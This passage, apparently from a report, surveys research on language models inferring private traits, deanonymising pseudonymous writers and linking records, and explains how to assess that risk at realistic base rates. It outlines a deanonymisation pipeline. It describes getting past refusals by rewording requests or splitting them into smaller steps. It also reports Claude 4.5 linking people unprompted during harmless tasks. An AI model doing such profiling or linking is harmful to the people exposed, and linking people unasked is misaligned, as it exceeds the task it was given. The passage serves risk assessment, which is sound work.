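The other comparison is with a person who has the same records and a reasonable amount of time. If an attentive colleague does just as well, the assistant adds speed and scale but no special insight. Assessors need to test what the assistant can infer rather than guess. In *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026), 240 people in the United States judged what a model could infer from snippets of text and did only a little better than chance.

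### From Facebook likes to Reddit comments

In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that Facebook "likes" predict private traits. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports that they studied over 58,000 users and could predict sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes in more than 80 per cent of cases. Personality was harder to predict, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 between the predictions and people's test results. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* explains that the researchers made a table of who had liked what, used singular value decomposition to reduce it to 100 numbers per person, and predicted the traits from those numbers. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted income from likes and status updates with a correlation of up to 0.43, which accounts for less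 than a fifth of the variation in income.

These researchers first had to find thousands of people with known traits and train a model on them. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) instead gave ready-made language models the comments of 520 randomly sampled Reddit users and asked for each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The 5,814 comments dated from 2012 to early 2016 and came from forums where people were likely to reveal these traits.

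Staab and colleagues worked out the true answers themselves by reading the profiles, which took about 112 hours. They could see which forum each comment came from and search the web in difficult cases, but the models could do neither. GPT-4, the best of the nine models, matched the researchers' answer on its first guess 85.5 per cent of the time and within three guesses 95.2 per cent of the time. The researchers estimate that the models did the work 240 times faster than human labellers and at a hundredth of the cost.

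The "hook turn" comment that pointed to Melbourne comes from this paper. Staab and colleagues wrote it as a stand-in for real posts, to protect the people who had posted them. It shows where models have an advantage over people, since most readers outside Australia would have to look the phrase up, while GPT-4 recognised it without a search. They also graded their cases by difficulty. On five of the traits, GPT-4 got 84 per cent right where a person would often need a web search, but only 78 per cent where a person would need more reasoning and no search.

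GPT-4's 85 per cent accuracy applies only to traits that a careful reader could already infer. Staab and colleagues used people's answers as the standard, so the experiment could not have shown a model beating people. They also kept only the answers of which they were at least "quite certain". There were 1,066 of these, or about two per person out of a possible eight, so GPT-4 was not scored on the other six traits of a typical user.

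### Results from 2025 and 2026

Changing the method has sometimes mattered more than changing the model when systems infer traits from written text. Du and colleagues tested Staab's single-prompt approach on SynthPAI, a public set of invented Reddit users. GPT-4 averaged 78 per cent across the eight traits and GPT-5 averaged 80. They then built AutoProfiler, which divides the work among four AI agents that plan, fetch comments, draw conclusions and resolve contradictions. With AutoProfiler, GPT-4 scored 87 per cent and GPT-5 scored 90.

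That gain may not be robust. Khan and colleagues compared the two methods on SynthPAI using GPT-4o and a marking scheme that accepted any compatible answer, such as an age range containing the true age. The single prompt scored 88.7 per cent and AutoProfiler 88.3. The difference in Du's results may therefore be partly due to prompts or marking. With scores this high, the benchmark is also of little use for assessing the stronger models of late 2026. Khan and colleagues also tested the single prompt on a harder set of 208 real Reddit users, with direct self-disclosures filtered out. It still got age and sex right 92 per cent of the time.

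Chat histories are a newer source, and people put a lot of information into them. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which donors described themselves, then had Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, infer the donors' country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. It scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always choosing the most common answer. But a much simpler statistical model scored 0.48 for age, so the language model added very little there. Country was also easier to infer because Brazilians wrote in Portuguese, and some mentions of home towns may have survived the filter, which looked for statements of age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity rather than place.

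Zaman and Garimella could compare chats with Google and YouTube histories for 212 donors in India. Chats were the best source for inferring education (0.78) and voting preference (0.52), Google searches for income (0.62), and YouTube searches for religion (0.83). An employer's records might also be good for inferring some traits and useless for others. A single conversation can occasionally be enough to profile someone. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 traits from one chat.

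Photographs can reveal a person's traits even when nobody is in them. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024), Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues tested models on pictures whose clues did not come from people's appearance, and found that more capable models were more accurate. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) extends this to collections of photos. Its system infers traits, such as health and personality, that a single image might not show.

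Location is the trait that researchers have studied most in photographs. In tests for *Not Where You Think* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash placed 58 per cent of images within 25 kilometres of the right spot, and GPT-5 mini placed 48 per cent. Gemini's median error was 9 kilometres, but its average was 521 because a few guesses were very far off. An assessor who saw only the average would think the model much less dangerous than it is. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) shows that models can work out a home address or neighbourhood from selfies taken in private settings. In a test on 50 such selfies, described in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 was significantly more accurate than non-experts. Newer or more expensive models are not always more accurate. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that GPT-5 Pro did no better than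 the older o4-mini-high on five especially hard photos from the investigative group Bellingcat.

Agents that can search the web start with much more material. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their agent only the names and affiliations of 30 consenting computer scientists. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it collected an average of 96 facts about each person in 21 minutes. Of these, 93 per cent were correct, which left about seven false ones per person. Human experts took 18 minutes and found 15 facts each, all correct. Many of the agent's facts were things it had looked up, such as email addresses, so the total reflects searching more than inference. Academics are also unusually easy to research, and Chen and colleagues chose them as a worst case.

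Huang and colleagues ran the test that most closely resembles the case of the employer's assistant. They gave AI assistants a file of memories about a user, including records that pointed to one sensitive trait, and asked them to handle routine requests such as booking a hotel or arranging a company dinner. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then tried to guess the trait from the reply alone. When told not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the trait, but the second model still identified it within three guesses in 25 per cent of cases, after allowing for chance. The figure was 16 per cent for both Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A case counted if the second model identified the trait from any of five replies, so the risk from a single reply is lower.

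Pregnancy was one of the ten traits. The assistants revealed it by asking for pasteurised food, alcohol-free drinks or an aisle seat. Most of the original records named the trait, so Huang and colleagues also tested a version with the trait names removed. Leakage from GPT-6.1 Sol hardly changed, at 20.6 per cent on the first guess compared with 21.0 per cent with the original records. An assistant can therefore pass on clues to a pregnancy even when the word does not appear in its files.

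### Real people or invented ones

Real profiles make a test realistic, but researchers can seldom share them. Staab and colleagues kept their Reddit data private because it contained so much about real people. As a result, nobody else can rerun their experiment exactly. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024), by Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, describes a public substitute called SynthPAI. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles covering the same eight traits, each with its own writing style. Language models then played these people in 103 discussion threads, with instructions to hint at each person's background without stating it. The researchers checked all 7,823 comments by hand and recorded which traits a reader could infer.

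People asked to tell SynthPAI's synthetic comments from real ones barely did better than guessing, and tests of 18 models on the synthetic comments supported the same conclusions as tests on real data. This makes SynthPAI a good way to compare models without exposing real people.

Text that a language model writes as invented people is less useful for estimating how often a model would be right about real people. When a language model writes as a 60-year-old woman, it draws on its ideas of how such women write. A second model trained on similar text probably has the same ideas, so it can score well by recognising a stereotype. Yukhymenko and colleagues' checking makes this problem worse, because they kept a label only if it matched the original profile. If an invented woman's comments led readers to take her for a man, they discarded that label.

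Real people do not all fit stereotypes. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of their model's explanations and found that it tended to classify people who asked about technical subjects as men, skilled programmers as Westerners, fluent writers of English as Americans and people with up-to-date interests as young. It correctly identified only half of the women and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It also missed nearly half of the Pakistanis, often classifying them as Americans or Britons. A test on invented users who all fit the stereotypes would not have revealed these errors.

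The same could happen with an invented workforce. A language model asked to write a pregnant employee's messages will probably have her stop drinking coffee and ask about leave. A real employee may never have drunk coffee and may avoid mentioning her pregnancy. The employer could use invented staff to compare one assistant with another, but it would need consenting volunteers to learn how well either works on real people. If it can't get volunteers, it should at least have people who have been through a pregnancy at work write some of the cases, including some with misleading clues.

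### What makes a score too high or too low

A test overstates a system's ability to infer if the test material gives away the answers. Staab and colleagues gave their lowest difficulty rating to about a quarter of their labels, often because the text mentioned the trait directly. When they ran the comments through software that deletes names, places and numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85 to 44 per cent on these easiest cases, but only from 69 to 62 per cent on the hardest. Much of the success on the easy cases therefore came from reading the answer rather than inferring it. Leaks can also be harder to spot. *Where or Who?* (2026) reports that the rankings of photo-location systems are reversed by "photographer leakage", in which a system may recognise who took a picture instead of working out where it was taken.

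Scores also rise when a model has memorised the profiles it is tested on. Companies train language models on text like old Reddit comments. Staab and colleagues checked for memorisation and found that the models had memorised only a few common links and quotations. That is reassuring about the models of 2023, but Du and colleagues warn that GPT-5, released after they had collected their data, may have trained on some of it. SynthPAI and its answers have been public since 2024. An assessor can avoid the problem by writing new cases and keeping them off the internet.

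Easy traits raise a system's average accuracy, even when the score for each trait is correct. Sex was the most common label in Staab's experiment, and GPT-4 got it right 98 per cent of the time. It was right only 63 per cent of the time for income, which had just 40 labels. Weighting every trait equally lowers the overall accuracy from 85.5 to 81 per cent. None of the eight traits was a health condition, so neither average is much evidence of whether a model could detect a pregnancy.

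An assessor who counts refusals as wrong answers will underestimate what a system can do. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google offers for in-depth research refused every request to profile someone, but the same model inside the researchers' own agent refused for only one person in 30. The assessor should report refusals separately and then try again with different wording or smaller steps, because a manager who wants an answer may do the same.

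Technical failures have a similar effect. AutoProfiler could not finish its work for 64 of Khan and colleagues' 208 real Reddit users, mostly those who had written a great deal. It scored 57 per cent when the unfinished cases were counted as wrong, but 82 per cent on the 143 users for whom every method produced an answer. The lower figure is fair for deciding whether to use AutoProfiler, but it is a poor guide to what someone could infer about the heaviest posters. They had left the most evidence, so they might be the easiest to profile with a tool that had a longer memory.

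## Testing whether a system can identify people and link their accounts

A system that correctly infers enough of a person's traits may also identify them, because few people share the same combination. In the employer's case, the staff survey is the obvious concern. If the assistant infers that the writer of an unsigned complaint has young twins and commutes from the coast, a manager will probably know who wrote it. An assessor therefore needs to find out how often the system identifies the right person and how often it names someone else.

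### Re-identification before language models

After Latanya Sweeney identified the Massachusetts governor's medical records, she examined how many other people could be singled out by birth date, sex and zip code. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) illustrates the calculation with a local voter list. Two sexes, five zip codes and 100 years of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, and the list had only 54,805 voters, so most of them could have a combination to themselves. The Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project* reports her estimate that these three facts probably made 87 per cent of Americans unique. Using town instead of zip code lowers the share to 53 per cent, and using county lowers it to 18 per cent. Golle repeated the main calculation on the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and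 got 63 per cent.

To name someone who is unique in a table, an attacker also needs a second list that includes names. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) describes how Sweeney's team tested this step on volunteers in a genome project. About 579 of them had given all three facts, and the team named 241. The project confirmed 97 per cent of those names, allowing for nicknames. Precision was very high, but recall was only about 40 per cent.

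*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that tastes, like demographics, can identify people. Netflix had released the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared these with public ratings on the Internet Movie Database and found the Netflix records of known users, which revealed their apparent political preferences. The method tolerated small errors in ratings and dates. It also gave more weight to rarely rated films, because two records that share an obscure documentary are more likely to belong to the same person than two that share a blockbuster.

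Location is even more revealing. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a mobile phone dataset. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* describes this as identifying users "with an accuracy of 95%". That overstates the result, because the phone records had no names attached. The figure varies between datasets. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75 per cent of people in Shenzhen. Adding people to the data offers little protection. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, three points singled out 98 per cent of people in a dataset of 100,000 and still 93 per cent in a dataset of a million.

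### Why pseudonymous writing stayed fairly safe

All of these methods compared one table with another, but a Reddit history is unstructured text. To match it to a name, someone had to read it, notice that the writer had mentioned a tram strike and a geology degree, and search for people who fitted. This could take a skilled investigator hours, so investigators did it only for targets who seemed worth the effort. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting protection "practical obscurity". Anyone determined enough could identify a pseudonymous writer, but identifying all of them would have taken too much work.

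Lermen and colleagues argue that language models have removed this protection, mainly by lowering the cost of an investigation. The models use the same clues that a good investigator would. Du and colleagues had come close to automating the work in 2025. They searched LinkedIn using the traits that AutoProfiler inferred from Reddit accounts, and counted how many people matched them. AutoProfiler left far fewer candidates than other methods, but a person still had to do the searching.

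### Getting true answers without exposing anyone

If researchers test deanonymisation on people who are really hiding their identity, they may expose them, and they usually cannot check whether the answer is right. Lermen and colleagues found two ways around these problems.

The first was to start with people who had made their identities public. Some users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, link to their LinkedIn pages in their profiles. The researchers recorded each link as the correct answer, then had a language model remove it, along with names, usernames and personal web addresses. They kept details that would not lead directly to the account's owner, such as the name of a local café, because a search for it would find only the café.

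The second method was to split one person's posts into two accounts and test whether a system could link them. The researchers split some Reddit histories by forum and others by date, leaving out a year in the middle so that the two halves would not discuss the same news.

Both methods probably make the task too easy. People who link to their LinkedIn page may not have cared about anonymity and may have been careless in other posts too. Two halves of one account are also likely to resemble each other more than a person's public account resembles a secret one. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say their recall figures may be too high. They expect wrong guesses to be no more common on ordinary profiles, which is plausible but untested.

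### Naming people with a web-searching agent

In the simplest experiment, a language model summarised each stripped account and passed the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 of 338 Hacker News users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave up on almost all the others. Its recall was 67 per cent and its precision 90 per cent. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct name cost at most about $6.

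The agent did worse when people revealed less about themselves. It named 13 of 25 Reddit users who posted in academic forums, but only 9 of 36 who asked for advice about software careers. Lermen and colleagues think this is because many in the second group discussed generic topics and never mentioned a distinctive employer or project.

For a more realistic test, they used interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which the AI company Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. They ran the agent on the 33 interviews in which scientists described past research. It offered 11 names and refused or gave up on the other 22 interviews. The researchers checked the names by hand and judged nine to be right, though they could not be certain. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) identified six scientists from the same collection, as did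 an earlier study by Tianshi Li. Neither team disclosed the names, so readers can't tell from the papers whether they are the same six people.

Ko and colleagues also revisited the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They removed any in which people had searched for their own names, then picked 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. Their agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. The researchers chose the 40 histories from about 1.6 million for being revealing, so the one-in-four success rate is far too high an estimate for search histories in general.

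Results from tests with live web search are also hard to interpret and reproduce. Lermen and colleagues could not separate the model's contribution from the search engine's because they could not see how the search worked. An assessor who repeats such a test a year later may get a different score only because the web has changed.

### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

Lermen and colleagues built a second system, without web access, to find out which part of the work the models were doing. It receives one profile and a fixed pool of candidates, and either picks a match or abstains. The researchers divide the work into four stages.

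In the extract stage, a language model reads someone's posts and summarises details that might help to identify them, such as jobs, places and interests. In the search stage, software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and shortlists the candidates with the closest embeddings. In the reason stage, a language model compares the shortlisted profiles and picks the most likely match, which a stronger model may check. In the calibrate stage, the system scores its confidence in each match, and the operator sets the confidence threshold for giving an answer. A higher threshold produces fewer matches and fewer mistakes.

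The main test used 987 LinkedIn profiles. For each one, the system had to find the owner's Hacker News account in a pool of about 89,000. For comparison, the researchers adapted Narayanan and Shmatikov's method, describing each person by 332 yes-or-no attributes such as programming languages, cities and employers. They scored each pair of people with a formula:

similarity = total weight of the attributes both people have ÷ total weight of the attributes either has

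An attribute shared by c people gets a weight of 1/log(1 + c), so one shared by ten people counts nearly four times as much as one shared by 10,000.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search plus reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
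| Search plus reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99 per cent precision, the older method found one of the 987 people. Embedding search found about 43, and adding reasoning at high effort raised that to about 445.

### The same accounts with a different method

For oversight, the comparison between these rows matters more than any single score. The accounts and the researchers' permission to read them were the same each time, so an auditor who checked only access would have recorded no difference between a system that could find one person and one that could find 445.

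It is hard to tell from this comparison how much reasoning contributed, because the methods also took different information from the accounts. The older one reduced each person to 332 attributes, while the newer ones used a summary of the person's posts. The improvement therefore came partly from extracting more information and partly from matching it better. An access rule would miss both, since both happen after the system has opened the account. The last two rows isolate the effect of reasoning better, because they differ only in the reasoning effort used by the checking model, GPT-5.2. More effort raised recall from 36.0 to 45.1 per cent at 99 per cent precision, but made no real difference at 90 per cent.

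The 45.1 per cent figure is also less reliable than it looks. At that precision, 445 correct answers allow only four or five wrong ones, so a few confident mistakes can change the result a lot. In a separate analysis of pool sizes, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0 per cent for reasoning at the same precision with the full pool, still far above the 4.2 per cent for embedding search.

Ko and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with the Netflix data. They gave the older method and two AI agents the same 1,000 anonymous rating histories and a fragment of one person's ratings with errors added, then tested whether each could identify that person. With eight films in the fragment, all three succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time. With only two films, GPT-5 succeeded 79 per cent of the time and Claude 4.5 only 53 per cent, although Claude's score varied widely between samples. The older method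 scored 56 or 60 per cent, depending on how far apart it allowed the dates to be. The 60 per cent figure is the fairer comparison because that setting allowed for the full 21-day error the researchers had added, but the paper's abstract uses 56. Measured against 60 per cent, GPT-5's advantage was about 19 percentage points, and it needed only general instructions in plain English, whereas experts had designed the older method for this task.

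### Larger pools and thinner evidence

Recall falls as the number of candidates grows, but slowly. At 90 per cent precision, Lermen and colleagues' system found 82 per cent of its targets among 100 candidates, 68 per cent among 1,000 and 55 per cent among 89,000. They fitted a line to these results:

recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

The figure therefore falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the pool. Extending this trend gives 45 per cent for a million candidates and 27 per cent for 100 million, but nobody has tested pools that large. The target was also always in the pool in this experiment, so an assessor would have to recalculate precision for a search in which few targets are in the pool.

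How much people reveal can matter more than the size of the pool. In one Reddit experiment, Lermen and colleagues split each of 9,781 film fans' accounts into two halves, posts in the site's main film forum and posts in some smaller ones, and extracted only the users' opinions about films. At 90 per cent precision, the system linked 3 per cent of users whose halves had only one film in common and 48 per cent of those with ten or more. In the experiment that split accounts by date, the system could use anything distinctive that people had written over the years, and it linked about a third of them at 99 per cent precision.

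Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity "no longer holds". Their evidence is convincing for people who post a lot of specific detail about their lives, but the claim is too strong for someone who uses a separate account mostly to chat about a popular film. The models they used date from late 2025, though, so newer ones may well do better.

### Matching documents to their authors

The Hacker News system relied mainly on what people said about themselves. Authorship matching also uses how they write, so it can work on a document with no personal details.

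Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, tested whether a system could link peer reviews by the same person. They used reviews from ICLR, an AI conference that publishes them without the reviewers' names. Given one review, the system uses embeddings to narrow tens of thousands of others to 2,000, then runs a tournament in which a language model compares ten reviews at a time with the original and sends the two most similar to the next round. The system repeats the tournament five times with different groups and ranks the reviews that keep winning highest.

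The researchers did not know who had written the reviews, so they asked nine volunteers to try the system on 25 cases and say which results they had written. Another review by the same person appeared in the top five in seven cases (28 per cent) and in the top 20 in 11 (44 per cent), though the sample was small. Random guessing would have put a match in the top 20 about 0.13 per cent of the time, but this is a weak comparison, because even a search for reviews on similar subjects would probably do better than chance. The system links reviews without naming anybody, but a single signed review in the group would identify the writer of them all.

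Zhang and Zhang also measured what the tournament added, using a collection of blog posts by known authors. With the full tournament, the top five included another post by the same blogger 74 per cent of the time. When they replaced the tournament with a single round of comparisons on the same posts, this fell to 40 per cent.

These systems choose from a pool of texts. Naming an author without a list of candidates is much harder. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (August 2026), models saw only a paper's title and abstract. When they could name anyone, their answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse, so the researchers gave them five possible authors for each paper.

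By December, the best models could often identify an author without a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access. Their largest test used 15,136 unpublished reviews from ICML 2020, another AI conference. One of the researchers, a former programme chair of the conference, ran this test himself so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55.5 per cent of the time, compared with 48.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 37.7 for Gemini 4 Argon, 22.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.4 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

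Much of Opus 5.5's success at identifying who wrote a paper may come from knowing who studies what, rather than from recognising writing style. When Desai and colleagues gave it only the title and abstract of 34 new research papers and asked who worked on the problem, it named one of the authors 53 per cent of the time. It reached 76 per cent when given the full text and asked directly who wrote it. A list of candidates also helps. On a sample of 2,000 ICML reviews, Fable 5.2's score rose from 55 to 76 per cent when it received the conference's public list of reviewers.

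This ability depends heavily on the model's familiarity with the writer. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It correctly attributed 76 per cent of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it correctly attributed 69 per cent of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2 per cent of those by users with no recent posts there. The model's reported confidence is also a fairly good guide to whether it is right. On recent public texts, it was correct 87 per cent of the time when it reported a confidence of at least 25 per cent, so someone using it could ignore its less confident answers.

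Desai and colleagues found that extra reasoning helps a model recall people it barely knows. Among Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, its success rate rose from 8 per cent at the lowest reasoning effort to 38 per cent at the highest, though there were only about 20 such accounts. In the Hacker News experiment, Lermen and colleagues took the gains from extra reasoning as evidence that memorised accounts could not fully explain their results. Memory may therefore have contributed more than they thought. As they point out, this would be little comfort to anyone whose posts are in the training data.

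### Linking people when nobody asked

A system may identify someone while doing an ordinary task. Ko and colleagues built InferLink to test for this. Each case has two small tables, one anonymised, and exactly one person appears in both. For example, a shop might have a table of customers' purchases and another of anonymous product reviews. The user either asks a harmless question, such as whether people who write reviews spend more, or asks the system to find the customer who appears in both tables.

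When the question was harmless, Claude 4.5 still linked the two records in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the type of clue, while GPT-5 did so in 0 to 25 per cent. When the user asked for the match outright, without naming a target, GPT-5 linked them in 80 to 90 per cent of cases. An assessor who tried only the harmless question would have concluded that GPT-5 could rarely link people, when it could usually do so on request.

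Each table had only ten rows, and the researchers had planted two rare features that matched, so the scores do not show how often this would happen in a real company. They still show that an assessor should test both kinds of request. Ko and colleagues similarly argue that privacy tests for AI agents should measure which identities an agent can infer, as well as what information it opens or discloses.

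### Testing the staff survey

A model working from memory alone is unlikely to identify an employee who writes little in public as the author of an unsigned complaint. Her employer's AI assistant poses a greater risk because it can compare the complaint with messages from everyone on the staff, which might be only a few hundred people.

The employer could test this by asking volunteers to write new, unsigned survey responses about invented grievances, then having the assistant pick out each writer from the whole staff. The assessor should mix in some responses by people who have never worked there, to see whether the assistant abstains or wrongly names an employee. This would be a better test than splitting volunteers' message histories, as Lermen and colleagues split Reddit accounts. One batch of work emails will resemble another more than it resembles an angry survey response, so splitting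 them would probably produce too high a score.

The assessor should then report recall at a fixed precision, such as 90 per cent, and list the wrong names separately, because an employee whom the assistant wrongly identifies as the complainer could suffer for it. The assessor should also ask the assistant for something harmless, such as a summary of the complaints by theme, and check whether the summary reveals who wrote them. A phrase such as "one parent in the finance team" may be enough to identify the writer.

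## Turning test scores into estimates of risk

Suppose the assessor tests the employer's assistant and reports that it is right about pregnancy 95 per cent of the time. The employer does not know how many pregnant employees the assistant would expose, or how many others it would wrongly name as pregnant. Both numbers depend on how many of the staff are pregnant, which the accuracy figure does not show.

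### A small error rate and a long list

Say the firm has 10,000 staff, of whom 200 are pregnant. The assistant finds 90 per cent of the pregnant employees, or 180 people. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,800, or 490 people. A manager who asks for a list gets 670 names, but only 27 per cent of the people on it are pregnant.

180 ÷ (180 + 490) ≈ 0.27

The assistant's overall accuracy is 94.9 per cent because it correctly answers "no" for most of the staff, but answering "no" for everyone would be 98 per cent accurate.

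The mix of people in a test can hide the problem. If the assessor had tried the same assistant on 200 pregnant volunteers and 200 others, it would have wrongly flagged only ten people, and 95 per cent of those it flagged would have been pregnant. Because the error rates are the same in both cases, an assessor who knows them can and should recalculate precision for the real workforce.

Now suppose the employer switches to a model that uses the same records and finds the same 180 people, but wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of the rest.

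| | Original model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant employees flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Other employees flagged | 490 | 49 |
| Precision | 27% | 79% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.9% | 99.3% |

The upgrade spares 441 people a false flag, but it leaves the 180 pregnant employees on the list worse off. When about one name in four was right, a manager had good reason to doubt any of them, and that doubt gave the pregnant employees some protection. The better model removes most of that protection, although nobody has gained access to any new records. The 49 people it still flags wrongly are also worse off, because a manager is more likely to believe a list that is usually right.

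The original list can also do harm. An employee on it has a 27 per cent chance of being pregnant, up from 2 per cent, and a manager filling a two-year post might decide that is too risky. Then 670 people would lose the chance of the job, though most of them are not pregnant.

### Targets who cannot be found

Deanonymisation tests have a similar problem. The web-searching agent that Lermen and colleagues tested on 338 Hacker News accounts got 226 names right and 25 wrong, but every account in the test had an owner who could be found. In practice, many pseudonymous accounts belong to people who have left no public information that would match.

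Suppose only one target in ten can be found, and the agent gives wrong names at the same rate as in the test, 7.4 per cent, whether or not the target can be found. Out of 1,000 targets, the agent correctly names 67 of the 100 that can be found and gives about 74 wrong names. Precision falls from 90 per cent to 47 per cent, so more than half of the people it names have nothing to do with the account.

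Lermen and colleagues give a general formula for this. If p is the share of targets who are findable, r the share of findable targets whom the system names correctly, w the share of findable targets whom it names wrongly, and u the share of unfindable targets for whom it offers any name at all, then

precision = p × r ÷ (p × r + p × w + (1 − p) × u).

The Hacker News test supplies r and w but not u, because it included no unfindable targets. The calculation above assumes that u equals w, which is questionable for this agent. When a target is findable, the agent can choose the right person instead of a wrong one, so it may give wrong names more often when the target is unfindable. Of the 112 findable people whom the agent failed to identify, it gave a wrong name for 25, or 22 per cent. If it gave wrong names for unfindable people at the same rate, 1,000 targets would produce about 208 wrong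 names and precision would be 24 per cent. But the agent may instead give up when it finds nobody suitable. If it offered a name for only 1 per cent of unfindable targets, precision would be 80 per cent.

Lermen and colleagues did measure u for a different system, which matched the two halves of Reddit histories split by date. They gave it 5,000 accounts whose other half was in the pool of 10,000 candidates and 5,000 whose other half was not. They report that, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system could link at least 9 per cent of the accounts that had one at 90 per cent precision, given a high enough confidence threshold.

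This answers the objection that rare targets make the method useless, but the data are too limited to support the one-in-10,000 figure. The system must have made no guesses about the 5,000 unmatched accounts at the chosen threshold, since a single one would have pulled the estimated precision at that rarity below 5 per cent. Seeing no errors in 5,000 trials is compatible with a true error rate of about six in 10,000. At that rate, and with matches that rare, fewer than 2 per cent of the system's links would be right. If one account in ten has a match, precision could stay above 90 per cent even at the same error rate. An assessor can therefore rely on the result for moderately rare targets but would need a far larger test for very rare ones.

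### Gain over the base rate

An assessor should report precision and recall at a realistic base rate, along with the gain over the base rate, the gain over a human or an older tool, the cost per person, calibration, and results by group.

The gain over the base rate is how much more often the system's guesses are right than random guesses. In the pregnancy example, the system's guesses are right 27 per cent of the time and random guesses 2 per cent, a gain of more than 13 times. Without this comparison, a poor system looks good when the trait is common. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, checked the profiles that data brokers sell to advertisers against survey panel members' own answers. The label "interested in sport" was right 87 per cent of the time. But about 67 per cent of Australians are interested in sport,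 so the label improved on random choice by only 30 per cent.

For other traits the brokers did no better than chance. On average they got gender right 42 per cent of the time, while random guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. When they labelled someone a man aged 25 to 54, they were right 24 per cent of the time, while picking internet users at random would find such men about 26.5 per cent of the time. Accuracy on this label ranged from 12 to 42 per cent across brokers, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Advertising platforms that combined brokers' data with their own optimisation software did much better, and 59 per cent of their advertisements reached the intended men.

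These field tests are old, but Neumann told The Record, for *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers*, that the profiles many brokers were selling in 2024 were no better than those he had measured eight years earlier. The audits are good evidence against taking a broker's labels at face value, but weaker evidence about what AI can infer, because much of the problem is in the input data. The brokers used browsing records tied to devices, which families share. Gender labels were right 51 per cent of the time in households without children and only 37 per cent in households with them. The employer's assistant does not have this problem, since each calendar belongs to a named person.

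### Gain over a human or an older tool

An assessor also needs to know whether the new system does better than existing methods. In many studies of life outcomes, the improvement is small. The best known is the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used a long-running survey of American families to predict six outcomes, such as school grades and eviction, for children at age 15 and their households. According to *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), the best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the top R² scores as 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a parent being laid off. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone.

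Six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, therefore used the same survey to predict 484. They started with more than 15,000 variables recorded between birth and age nine, and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome at age 15. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the chosen model was no better than guessing the average. They also measured what they call skill:

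skill = R² of the best procedure − R² of a model using one variable

Median skill was 0.01, so all that machinery added almost nothing to a single well-chosen fact.

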